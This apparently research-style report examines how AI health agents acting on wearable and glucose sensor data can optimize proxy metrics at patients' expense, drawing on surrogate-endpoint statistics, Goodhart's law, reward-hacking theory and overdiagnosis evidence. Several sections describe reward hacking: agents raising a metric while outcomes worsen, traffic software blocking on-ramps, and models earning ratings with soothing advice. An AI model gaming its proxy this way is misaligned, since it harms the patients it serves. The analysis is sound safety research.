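# Proxy optimization risks when AI health agents act on continuous biosensor data

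## Health agents, biosensors and the basic terms

A health agent is an AI system that interprets a person's health data and uses it to give advice, make referrals, or order or adjust treatment. Much of that data now comes from biosensors, which are devices worn on the body or under the skin that measure it repeatedly, such as watches, rings, ECG patches and glucose sensors. According to *How Wearables and AI Will Reshape Healthcare* (2026), an article by the market research firm IDC, companies sold 164 million smartwatches worldwide in 2025. For years, most biosensors displayed numbers that wearers had to interpret themselves. By late 2026, some manufacturers had added AI coaches, and one had added access to doctors.

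Some drugs have improved a measured number while the patients who took them did no better, or did worse. Some tests on healthy people have also found real disease that would never have troubled them. A system that measures the body all day and acts to improve the measurements could plausibly cause both problems.

The term "health agent" covers quite different kinds of software. In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) lists three distinguishing features: planning toward a goal, using tools and adjusting actions to intermediate results. A chatbot that reads a month of sleep data and books a consultation fits that description. The controller in an insulin pump fits it less well, and whether it counts as AI at all is debatable. This report still includes it because it is the clearest existing case of software that acts on biosensor data without a person approving each action.

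### From signal to action

A ring worn overnight can shine light into the finger and use a detector to measure how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the finger and changes that amount slightly, so the detector records a wave with one crest per beat. This method is called photoplethysmography (PPG), and the wave is the raw signal.

Software first turns the wave into derived metrics. The number of crests per minute during quiet sleep gives a resting heart rate, and the variation in the gaps between crests gives heart rate variability. Gaps with no regular pattern can produce a flag for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms. A sleep score combines several metrics into one number, using weights chosen by the manufacturer. The next step is interpretation, which makes a claim about the person, for example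 that her heart rate is high for her and she may be getting ill. The last step is an action, which may be advice, a referral or a dose.

The smart-ring maker Oura sells a product that covers most of this chain. According to Oura's *Health Radar* (2026), a help page for a feature that reached its first users in June, the software examines nighttime PPG over a 30-day window for patterns related to blood pressure. It needs at least 15 nights of data to build a baseline, and it doesn't give a blood pressure reading in the usual units. If it finds a pattern above its threshold, the app shows an alert; otherwise the wearer sees no result. US members can open a chat from the alert with what Oura calls an AI doctor, which has access to their ring data and records. Counsel Health, a primary care company, provides the AI doctor. According to Oura's *Introducing Health Radar*, members can then message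 a Counsel physician, who can draw up a treatment plan and fill prescriptions.

The first source of error is the contact between sensor and skin. A loose ring spoils the signal, as does sleeping on an arm until it goes numb. Better hardware reduces these errors. Derived metrics also depend on judgment, because somebody has to choose the window length and the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, and measurement alone can't determine how many false alarms one true case is worth. Two metrics from the same night can also disagree. Oura warns that its Readiness Score can stay high while Symptom Radar, which searches temperature, breathing and heart data for early signs of respiratory illness, shows strain. It also acknowledges that Symptom Radar will sometimes alert people who feel fine and miss people who feel unwell.

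An accurate reading can still be misinterpreted. A resting heart rate eight beats per minute above normal may reflect flu, wine with dinner, pregnancy or a new medicine, and the sensor cannot distinguish these causes. Choosing what to do is mostly a matter of judgment, because someone has to weigh the chance of benefit against the side effects and inconvenience for that person. Two people with identical readings may reasonably choose differently.

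Unlike a one-off blood test, the ring keeps measuring after the agent acts. The agent can then adjust its next action based on whether the number changed, but the new readings do not show whether the person avoided a stroke.

### Four degrees of action

Some health agents only show the wearer a metric or an interpretation. On September 9, 2026, Apple (2026) introduced the Apple Watch Series 12, which measures heart rate and its variability more often than earlier models and computes a readiness score from them. Apple also announced a Health Age feature for later in the year, which compares a user's metrics with their age. The wearer decides what to do about either number, though a Health Age above their real age is not neutral information.

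An agent that recommends also proposes an action, such as an earlier night, a rest day or a question for the doctor. Google's Fitbit Edge, a fitness tracker, went on sale on October 27, 2026, with Google Health Coach, coaching software that runs on the company's Gemini models (Rojas, 2026, *Google's Fitbit Edge tracker arrives with Gemini coaching software*). Its suggestions take effect only if the user acts on them.

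When a health agent makes a referral or places an order, another part of the health system acts on it. On November 10, 2026, Oura announced that it would buy Counsel Health for $625 million in cash and combine Counsel's service with data from its rings (Reuter, 2026, *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy*). Oura plans to offer its six million members triage, diagnostic evaluation, prescriptions and specialist referrals inside the app (Pennic, 2026, *Oura Acquires Counsel Health for $625M*). A small version of this is already running. Oura describes a 68-year-old member who had food poisoning the day before she was due to inject a GLP-1 drug and asked the app's AI advisor whether to wait. The advisor referred her to Counsel, where a doctor reviewed her history and ring data and decided she should delay the shot by a day.

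An agent that treats a patient changes the therapy directly. In automated insulin delivery, the established example, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a program raises or lowers the flow from an insulin pump. In October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the twiist system for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). No one approves the individual adjustments, but Isaacs (2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*) points out that these systems still rely on people to announce their meals and exercise.

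The more an agent can do on its own, the more harm its errors do and the fewer people can catch them. At present, the agents that treat patients handle one drug and one sensor, while the agents that will discuss any symptom go no further than referring the user to care. Parts of the industry want one agent to do both. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, quotes a wearables executive at the HLTH conference who spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

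### Proxies, outcomes and reward hacking

Patient outcomes are how long a person lives and how they feel and function. Examples include having a stroke and being able to climb the stairs without stopping. Patients want medicine to improve their outcomes, but many outcomes take years to appear, and no wrist sensor measures them well.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. Someone who wants to be fitter and aims for 10,000 steps a day has adopted a proxy, usually a harmless one. A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of a patient outcome. A three-month trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure, because a trial that counted strokes would need many more patients and several years. The main trial of the twiist system also used surrogates. It followed 307 adults for 13 weeks, and Bellini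 reports that HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.7 percentage points, while time in range rose from 57% to 73%. Time in range is the share of the day that glucose stays between set limits, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. Both measures are surrogates for the damage that high glucose does to eyes, kidneys and arteries. The trial also recorded no cases of severe hypoglycemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar that patients feel directly.

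Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its proxy but does worse on the true objective than an ordinary baseline would. For example, a weight-loss app that measures success only by the Monday weigh-in might drift into advising users to drink very little on Sunday. Their Monday weight would fall, but they would be no thinner, have headaches, and be worse off than without the app. The definition includes a baseline because all proxies are imperfect, and an imperfect proxy can still lead to better results than usual care.

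### False positives and overdiagnosis

People often confuse false positives with overdiagnosis because both begin with an alert to somebody who feels well. A false positive is an alert or test result that indicates a condition the person does not have. For example, a watch flags atrial fibrillation (AF), but an ECG shows a normal rhythm apart from a few harmless extra beats. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. For example, a routine blood test leads to the discovery of a slow-growing prostate cancer in a man of 75. The diagnosis is correct, but he gains nothing from it because he dies of a heart attack at 84 without the cancer ever causing symptoms.

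Suppose that watches flag AF in 100 people and ECG patches then confirm it in 70. The other 30 are false positives. They have had some worry and an unnecessary test, but most face no further consequences. Suppose also that in 20 of the 70, the AF would never have led to a symptom or a stroke. Those 20 are overdiagnosed, and no test can distinguish them from the other 50. Many of them may take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and therefore strokes but increases bleeding, for the rest of their lives. If one of them never has a stroke, patient and doctor will probably credit the drug. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups of people who had the test with groups who did not.

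False positives and overdiagnosis also need different remedies. A perfect detector would eliminate the 30 false positives, but all 20 overdiagnosed people would still be overdiagnosed. It might well add to their number by detecting brief episodes of AF that a less sensitive device would have missed. IDC predicts that AI will continue to reduce false positives and false negatives in wearables, which may well happen without reducing overdiagnosis.

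### How a metric becomes a target

A health agent can come to optimize a metric by three routes, and one product may combine them.

The developer may train the agent on the metric. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward, a number the developer has to define. For an insulin-dosing program, the obvious measurement to include in the reward is the glucose reading, which arrives every few minutes, whereas kidney failure takes decades to develop. The finished program has no access to the developer's reasons for caring about glucose. Language models can acquire a target in a similar way when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and soothing advice may earn better ratings than correct advice.

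A person may also ask the agent to improve something. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025) describes a Google research prototype built to handle requests such as how to improve one's sleep. One of its components turns vague questions, such as whether the user is getting fitter, into a plan for statistical analysis of wearable data. To do this, it has to choose a measurable stand-in for fitness. If it chooses resting heart rate, a user who wanted to feel better has in effect asked for a lower resting heart rate, perhaps without noticing.

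The third route is payment. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance program for older people, started a ten-year payment experiment called ACCESS. Nearly 200 organizations joined at the start, according to O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*. They use apps, wearables, coaching and medication management to care for people with chronic conditions, and CMS pays them mainly for results. CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* lists blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, HbA1c and weight as the "outcome measures" for the early heart and metabolic track. These are markers, even though CMS calls them outcome measures; patients can't feel their LDL level, for example. The tracks for depression and chronic pain rely on questionnaires about how patients feel and function, which are closer to actual outcomes.

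According to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, an organization receives full payment in the first period only if at least half of its patients meet all their required targets. One possible target is a 10-point fall in blood pressure. A company can achieve this with a well-chosen drug, or merely on paper by taking the first reading just after the patient has climbed the stairs. Blood pressure is a reasonable surrogate, and paying for it may do more good than paying for phone calls. But the metric can become a target even if the company never writes it into software, because managers who know what CMS pays for can shift alert thresholds, default advice and staff time toward it. The wearable makers Whoop and Withings take part in ACCESS, and Counsel Health (2026) has announced that it will join in early 2027 in collaboration with Oura.

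Referrals also bring in money. After a free month, access to Counsel's AI and doctors costs Oura's members $159 a year. Once the acquisition closes, one company will both issue the alert and sell the consultation, so a false alarm may gain the company a subscriber while worrying the wearer and wasting their time. Having this incentive does not prove that Oura acts on it.

The route determines who can fix the problem. A developer can change a reward and a designer can rewrite an instruction, but only the payer can change what it pays for.

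### The question

Ardic finds that the evidence on clinical AI agents is still largely technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. This report therefore has to rely heavily on related evidence from drug trials, screening programs and simulations to judge whether the known failures of medicine carry over to health agents, and whether continuous, automated action makes them better or worse.

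There are serious reasons to expect health agents to improve care. Averaging thirty nights of data reduces the noise that makes a single clinic reading unreliable. An agent can compare people with their own baseline instead of a population average, and it can reverse a bad adjustment within minutes, when a patient might otherwise wait three months for the next appointment. IDC adds the classic argument for screening, that catching disease early almost always saves money and reduces suffering.

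That last claim holds only if the disease would have progressed and early treatment works better than late treatment. In cases of overdiagnosis, the disease would not have progressed. Continuous measurement also creates more chances for false alarms and detects milder and briefer abnormalities, whose significance nobody has established. Automation then removes some of the people who might have noticed that a patient looked unwell despite normal readings.

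The risk depends heavily on how quickly harm shows up in the data the agent receives. If an insulin controller doses too aggressively, the sensor detects the drop in glucose within the hour, and the controller can cut insulin delivery. But when a watch's AF alert leads to someone taking an anticoagulant they didn't need, a bleed may occur two years later and be treated at a hospital whose records never reach the watch's maker.

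## Theory: why improving a proxy can worsen the outcome

Medical statisticians and AI researchers ran into this problem separately. Statisticians met it in the 1980s, when they hoped to shorten trials by measuring changes in a marker instead of counting deaths. AI researchers met it when they trained software to earn a reward and got behavior that nobody wanted. The two fields use mostly different terms but share much of the same reasoning, and the differences in their reasoning matter a good deal for health agents.

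### What a marker must do to replace an outcome

Some trial specialists in the 1980s would accept a marker as a surrogate endpoint if it was easy to measure and correlated well enough with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed something much stricter. On his definition, a marker is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check against data:

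λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome, such as death or stroke, occurs at time t, S is the history of the marker up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equation requires that knowing the treatment not improve a doctor's estimate of risk once the doctor knows the patient's marker history. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must therefore occur through the marker. Prentice also required the marker to provide some information about the outcome.

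Correlation is a much weaker property than the criterion because it describes how patients differ from one another under existing care, not what happens when a treatment changes the marker. An undiagnosed tumor can make someone walk less, so a falling step count may predict death, but walking more would not shrink the tumor.

A treatment can also affect survival directly, for example through lethal toxicity. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on markers in cancer trials, distinguishes two cases. If the risk of lethal toxicity is unrelated to how much the marker improves, a larger improvement still indicates longer survival. If the risk rises in proportion to the benefit the treatment produces through the marker, improving the marker may not help the patient. An agent that keeps raising a dose until the marker improves is more likely to produce the second case.

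Prentice argued that a marker's validity depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, he wrote, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Drug trials mostly avoid this problem because their treatments are fixed in advance, but a health agent asked to lower someone's resting heart rate can choose among recommending running, recommending less alcohol and suggesting a question for the doctor about beta blockers. Evidence that resting heart rate is a valid marker for one of these doesn't show that it is valid for the others.

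Even a well-chosen marker can fail the test. Prentice considered judging breast cancer screening programs by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of breast cancer deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict. He called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

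### The surrogate paradox

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 will die over some period without treatment. Half have a high marker and a 1.5% risk of death, and the other half have a low marker and a 0.5% risk. A drug moves 1,000 people from the high group to the low group, which should prevent 10 deaths based on the marker alone. But the drug also damages an organ outside the marker's pathway, adding 25 deaths spread evenly across everyone, for a net increase of 15 deaths.

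| | High marker | Low marker | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5,000 people, 75 deaths (1.5%) | 5,000 people, 25 deaths (0.5%) | 100 |
| Treated, as the marker predicts | 4,000 people, 60 deaths (1.5%) | 6,000 people, 30 deaths (0.5%) | 90 |
| Treated, with the other effect | 4,000 people, 70 deaths (1.75%) | 6,000 people, 45 deaths (0.75%) | 115 |

Among the treated, people with a low marker still die less than half as often as people with a high one. A company that followed only its own users would correctly conclude that the drug improves the marker and that the marker predicts survival. It would see the harm only by comparing treated and untreated people at the same marker level, where 0.75% of the treated die, against 0.5% of the untreated. Prentice's equation fails here because it requires those two rates to be equal.

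In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the marker, a better marker improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The best-known examples from medicine are the heart-rhythm drugs in the CAST trial and the cholesterol drug torcetrapib. Chen and colleagues also showed that the standard criteria for a surrogate, including Prentice's statistical criteria, do not rule out the paradox. Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between marker and outcome does not determine the direction of the treatment's effect on the outcome either.

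A drug can improve average blood pressure and still increase deaths, even if it has no side effects and lower pressure is better for every patient. Suppose it lowers pressure by 10 points in 8,000 low-risk people and raises it by 10 points in 2,000 high-risk people, whose pressure was the highest to begin with. The average falls by 6 points. If the drop prevents one death per 1,000 people in the low-risk group and the rise causes ten per 1,000 in the high-risk group, there are 8 fewer deaths in the first group and 20 more in the second, a net increase of 12.

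According to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), three conditions together rule the paradox out:

- Outcomes improve as the marker improves, over its whole range.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker in the right direction, which is more than improving its average.
- Among people with the same marker value, the treated do no worse than the untreated.

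The blood pressure example violates the second condition, and the table above shows violations of the third. Glucose violates the first because lower is better only down to a point, below which people can faint or have seizures.

These conditions guarantee only the direction of the effect across a group, but an agent advises one person at a time. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) adds the requirement that if most individuals benefit as judged by the marker, most should also benefit in the outcome.

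Checking the conditions requires outcome data, which people use markers to avoid collecting. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider an earlier study that measured both marker and outcome and a new one that measured only the marker. They generate many relations between marker and outcome that differ somewhat from the one in the earlier study, and calculate how often the new treatment would do harm under them. If slight differences are enough to make the treatment harmful, the good result on the marker is weak evidence that it helps.

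In the 10,000-person example, the improved marker predicts 10 fewer deaths, so a side effect that raises the death rate by 0.1 percentage points at every marker level would cancel the entire benefit. People at lower risk, including many who wear smart rings, have less to gain from a better marker, so a smaller side effect can cancel their benefit.

### Goodhart's law and incomplete objectives

AI researchers usually start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four kinds.

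Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If an agent tries twenty bedtime routines and keeps the one with the highest sleep score, part of that score was luck, and next month's score will probably be lower. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is often harmless, since the winning routine may still be the best of the twenty, but the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with real differences in the goal, the highest proxy scores can coincide with worse results. A loose strap may well produce sensor errors of this type, mostly tiny but occasionally enormous.

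Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which people have observed its relation to the goal. Clinicians learn that lower glucose is better mostly from patients whose glucose is high, and a program that keeps applying this rule as glucose falls will eventually push someone's glucose too low.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the metric without changing the outcome it stands for. Fit people tend to have a low resting heart rate. A beta blocker also lowers the rate, but it does so by acting directly on the heart and doesn't make the person fitter. This is close to what Prentice worried about.

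In adversarial Goodhart, someone else manipulates the proxy to serve their own goals. For example, if a payer rewards clinics for lowering patients' blood pressure, a clinic might take a patient's first reading just after they climb the stairs, so that later readings look like an improvement. More careful modeling of the body would not solve this problem, because it comes from the clinic's incentives.

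*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines another problem, an objective that omits some of what people care about. In its model, a person values several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the software's objective includes only some. The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes whose squares may sum to no more than 100. The same arithmetic applies to a health coach. Suppose a man's blood pressure, glucose, sleep and social life score 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the coach optimizes only blood pressure and glucose. As it shifts his time and willpower toward those two, he may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20, and a trial that ended there would correctly report a success. If the coach continues, he ends near 7, 7, 0 and 0, a total of about 14, which is lower than where he started, even though the coach's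 own score has risen throughout, from 2 to about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process of optimizing a proxy converges, it leaves every attribute the proxy omits at its minimum. They note that this may not be bad overall. The loss can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can fall very far and gains elsewhere can't make up for it. Both conditions seem plausible for the human body, since no amount of good glucose control compensates for a failed liver. In their model, a person can avoid the loss by revising the objective at intervals, provided that person notices which attributes are getting worse.

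### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a careful designer could choose a proxy that is safe however hard the software optimizes it. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation. A proxy and a true objective are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true value.

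Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy omits the kitchen, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy and lower the true value.

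The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can clean on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the software can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value.

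Limiting the software to a fixed set of policies helps somewhat. For any finite set with real differences in behavior, some useful unhackable proxy exists, though the designer may not have found it. A device that switches among five approved dosing programs is therefore less exposed to this risk than a language model that can recommend anything.

The result is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones. A proxy counts as hackable if any harmful switch exists, even one the software would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Time in range and the number of app openings are both hackable proxies for the health of someone with diabetes, but time in range is the better proxy.

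### A guarantee that weakens with distance

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) avoid this problem by judging a proxy against a base policy, the existing way of acting. For a health agent, the base policy would typically be usual care. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as the last few hours of glucose readings, and takes some action, such as giving a dose. Each combination of state and action has a true reward and a proxy reward.

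*Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* defines a proxy as correlated if its rewards correlate positively with the true rewards over the states and actions that occur under a base policy. A correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, average speed was a correlated proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove the way people drive. Software that optimized speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

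Their Theorem 5.1 limits how bad things can get. With R for the true reward, P for the proxy, π for the new policy and π₀ for the base policy, it reads:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ(P) − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

J is the average reward that a policy earns over time, with later rewards counting for less. σ(R) and σ(P) are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, so the left side is the true gain and the first term in the braces is the proxy gain, each in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy leads to each combination of state and action. Dividing a combination's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy gives a ratio, and the divergence is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. It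 is 0 when the policies behave identically, 1 when the average ratio is 2, and 4 when the average ratio is 5.

To prove this, we measure both rewards in standard deviations and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

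Suppose r is 0.6 and the agent has raised the proxy by 1 standard deviation. The square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, so with a divergence of 1, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.8) / 0.6, or 0.33 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the agent's dashboard would show the same improvement, but the penalty doubles to 1.6 and the bound becomes (1 − 1.6) / 0.6, or −1.0. The patient could then be 1 standard deviation worse off without contradicting the theorem.

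A gain of 1 standard deviation on the proxy requires a divergence of at least 1, so the largest gain this theorem can guarantee here is 0.33. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound by solving for the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the same example, this bound is 0.60 at a divergence of 1 and about −0.79 at a divergence of 4. Both bounds reach zero at a divergence of about 1.56, so the newer one guarantees a larger gain below that point but does not extend the range of divergences where a gain is guaranteed.

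A negative bound doesn't predict harm. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves both the proxy and the true reward even though the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also requires that the new policy take only actions the base policy sometimes takes, so it doesn't cover an agent that tries a drug combination never used in usual care. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the true reward for such untried actions could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation.

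An agent can cause harm even if each of its actions stays close to usual care. Laidlaw and colleagues found in a simulator that an insulin program giving slightly less than usual at every step can end with glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore apply their penalty to the patient states a policy leads to rather than to its individual actions.

### Lining up the two literatures

Most of the ideas have a counterpart in the other field:

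| Clinical statistics | AI theory |
|---|---|
| Patient outcome | True reward |
| Surrogate endpoint | Proxy reward |
| Earlier study that recorded marker and outcome | Experience under the base policy |
| New treatment, judged by the marker | New policy, optimized for the proxy |
| Marker predicts outcome among patients | Correlation r under the base policy |
| Effect outside the marker's pathway | Attribute missing from the objective |
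| Surrogate paradox | Reward hacking |

The remedies are also similar. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect randomized trial is consistent with many accounts of who benefited and why. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) choose how to use a marker so that it performs as well as possible under the least favorable of these accounts. Ignoring the marker scores zero, and when the data are compatible with harm, their method shrinks toward ignoring it. Liu, Sun and Zheng use the same form of optimization to train a policy against the least favorable true reward.

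Each field can also fill a gap in the other. Statisticians mostly study a treatment that somebody has already chosen, and have worked less on software that searches thousands of options for whatever moves the marker. AI theory covers that search but is much weaker on hidden causes, where the correspondence between the two fields fails.

### Where the match fails

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and the action, and that this dependence stays fixed when the policy changes. A programmer can make both assumptions true in a simulator, but in a patient, the same reading and the same dose can have different results because of something no sensor measured.

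In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with identical watch readings, 700 have healthy kidneys and 300 have weak ones. A drug adds a month of life for people with healthy kidneys and shortens the lives of the others by five months. Doctors ask about kidney disease before prescribing. They treat 500 people, 475 with healthy kidneys and 25 with weak ones, for a total gain of 350 months. An agent has data only on the readings, the prescriptions and their results. It learns that about half of the people with this reading receive the drug, with good results, so it also treats 500, chosen at random. About 350 of them have healthy kidneys and 150 have weak ones, for a total loss of about 400 months.

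In the agent's data, its prescribing looks identical to usual care because every combination of reading and prescription occurs as often as before. The divergence is therefore zero, and the theorem would imply that the patients are no worse off. Yet they have lost 750 months compared with the doctors' care. The theorem is still valid, but its assumption failed here because the drug's effect depended on kidney function, which was missing from the state. When the records include kidney function, the divergence rises from zero to about 0.78.

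Statisticians call the kidneys in this example an unmeasured confounder, and have studied such cases for decades. Hsiao and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of marker values changes but their meaning doesn't, from concept shift, in which the same value comes to imply a different outcome. Chi-squared divergence measures covariate shift over states and actions. The kidney example is concept shift, and so is the drug in the 10,000-person table if the agent's records contain only the marker. Their method of testing altered relations between marker and outcome is probably a better guide than chi-squared divergence for a health agent with few sensors, although it doesn't show which alterations are realistic.

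Delayed outcomes are also a problem because J gives later rewards less weight. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 210,000 steps in two years. If each step counts for 0.01% less than the one before, a bleed two years from now has less than a billionth of its full weight. A developer can choose a slower discount, but the state must then also include whatever the body accumulates over those years. Prentice similarly noted that the benefit of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to arrive and may never make up for the earlier damage.

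Computing r requires true rewards for the states and actions of usual care, but no one can assign a true reward to a single night's heart rhythm when the outcome of interest is a stroke that might happen years later. In practice, a developer would have to estimate r from studies that followed patients until their outcomes were known.

Of the agents now in use, insulin controllers probably come closest to meeting the theorem's assumption, because the sensor measures the quantity that the drug acts on. Even so, the sensor doesn't record an unannounced meal or the start of an infection. An agent that recommends anticoagulants based on watch data is much further from meeting the assumption, because a watch can track heart rhythm for years without detecting a stomach ulcer that could cause the patient to bleed on the drug.

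## Population data: how testing healthy people leads to overdiagnosis

Many people have a small abnormality that meets the definition of a disease but will never trouble them. Epidemiologists call these cases the reservoir of harmless disease. Doctors who examine only people with symptoms miss most of these cases. Once they start testing healthy people, the number of diagnoses depends heavily on how many people they test and how small an abnormality the test can detect.

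The best evidence comes from cancer, because many regions have kept registries of cases and deaths for decades. Smart rings don't detect tumors, but the same reasoning applies to any condition with a mild form that often goes unnoticed, and brief AF is probably one.

### Why survival rises when no death is postponed

Earlier diagnosis can make patients appear to survive longer even when they die at the same age, because survival is measured from the date of diagnosis. This is called lead-time bias. For example, a man who will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do survives three years after diagnosis if his symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67. If a screening test finds the tumor when he is 62, he survives eight years after diagnosis and still dies at 70. If all of a hospital's cancer patients were like him, screening would raise its five-year survival rate from 0% to 100%.

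Measuring survival from birth instead of from diagnosis removes the bias that earlier diagnosis creates. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* describes early Japanese studies of screening for neuroblastoma, a rare cancer of nerve cells in young children. The studies measured survival from diagnosis and found a large benefit. When an Australian specialist reanalyzed the results using the children's dates of birth, the benefit disappeared, and New South Wales then dropped its plans to screen.

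Length bias arises because a test is more likely to catch slow-growing tumors than fast-growing ones. Suppose a slow tumor spends five years large enough to detect but too small to cause symptoms, and a fast one spends six months. A single test is ten times as likely to fall within the slow tumor's window. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix et al., 2002) reported a German trial in which screening detected neuroblastoma in 149 children, 3 of whom (2%) died. Another 55 children tested negative and developed the cancer later, and 14 of them (25%) died. Despite this difference, screening did not appear to reduce deaths overall. The cancer killed 1.3 per 100,000 screened children, compared with 1.2 per 100,000 children in the states without screening.

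Measuring every day should reduce length bias, since even the fast tumor's window lasts about 180 days. It does not reduce lead-time bias or overdiagnosis.

Overdiagnosis raises the survival rate by adding patients who were never in danger. Suppose doctors in a city diagnose cancer in 100 people with symptoms, and 40 die within five years, a survival rate of 60%. The city then starts screening and finds another 300 people whose tumors would never have caused harm. The number of deaths is still 40, but there are now 400 patients, so the survival rate is 90%.

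### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening program in 1999. It didn't cover the thyroid, but clinics that already owned ultrasound machines offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. Gilbert Welch, a Dartmouth physician, co-wrote a 2014 analysis of the Korean data. In The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, he points out that the scans also earned clinics money afterward, because they found many nodules and led to many biopsies.

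Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, reviewed the records of 5,796 patients from the national registry. Between 1999 and 2008, thyroid cancer incidence rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Tumors under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase, and median tumor size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. The share of tumors found through screening grew from 15% to 56%.

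The number of adults newly diagnosed with thyroid cancer kept rising until 2012, when it reached 44,174, up from 15,943 in 2006 (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*). Thyroid cancer killed between 300 and 400 people a year throughout, or about 1 in 100,000.

Kang and colleagues reported that an average of about 93% of the new patients had surgery. They also counted people who needed care more than a month after the operation for paralyzed vocal cords or for damaged parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood. In each year from 2006 to 2015, the number of these people equaled 14.1% to 20.5% of the new cases. In 2012, there were almost 7,000 of them. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid in about two-thirds of patients, who then need replacement hormone for life.

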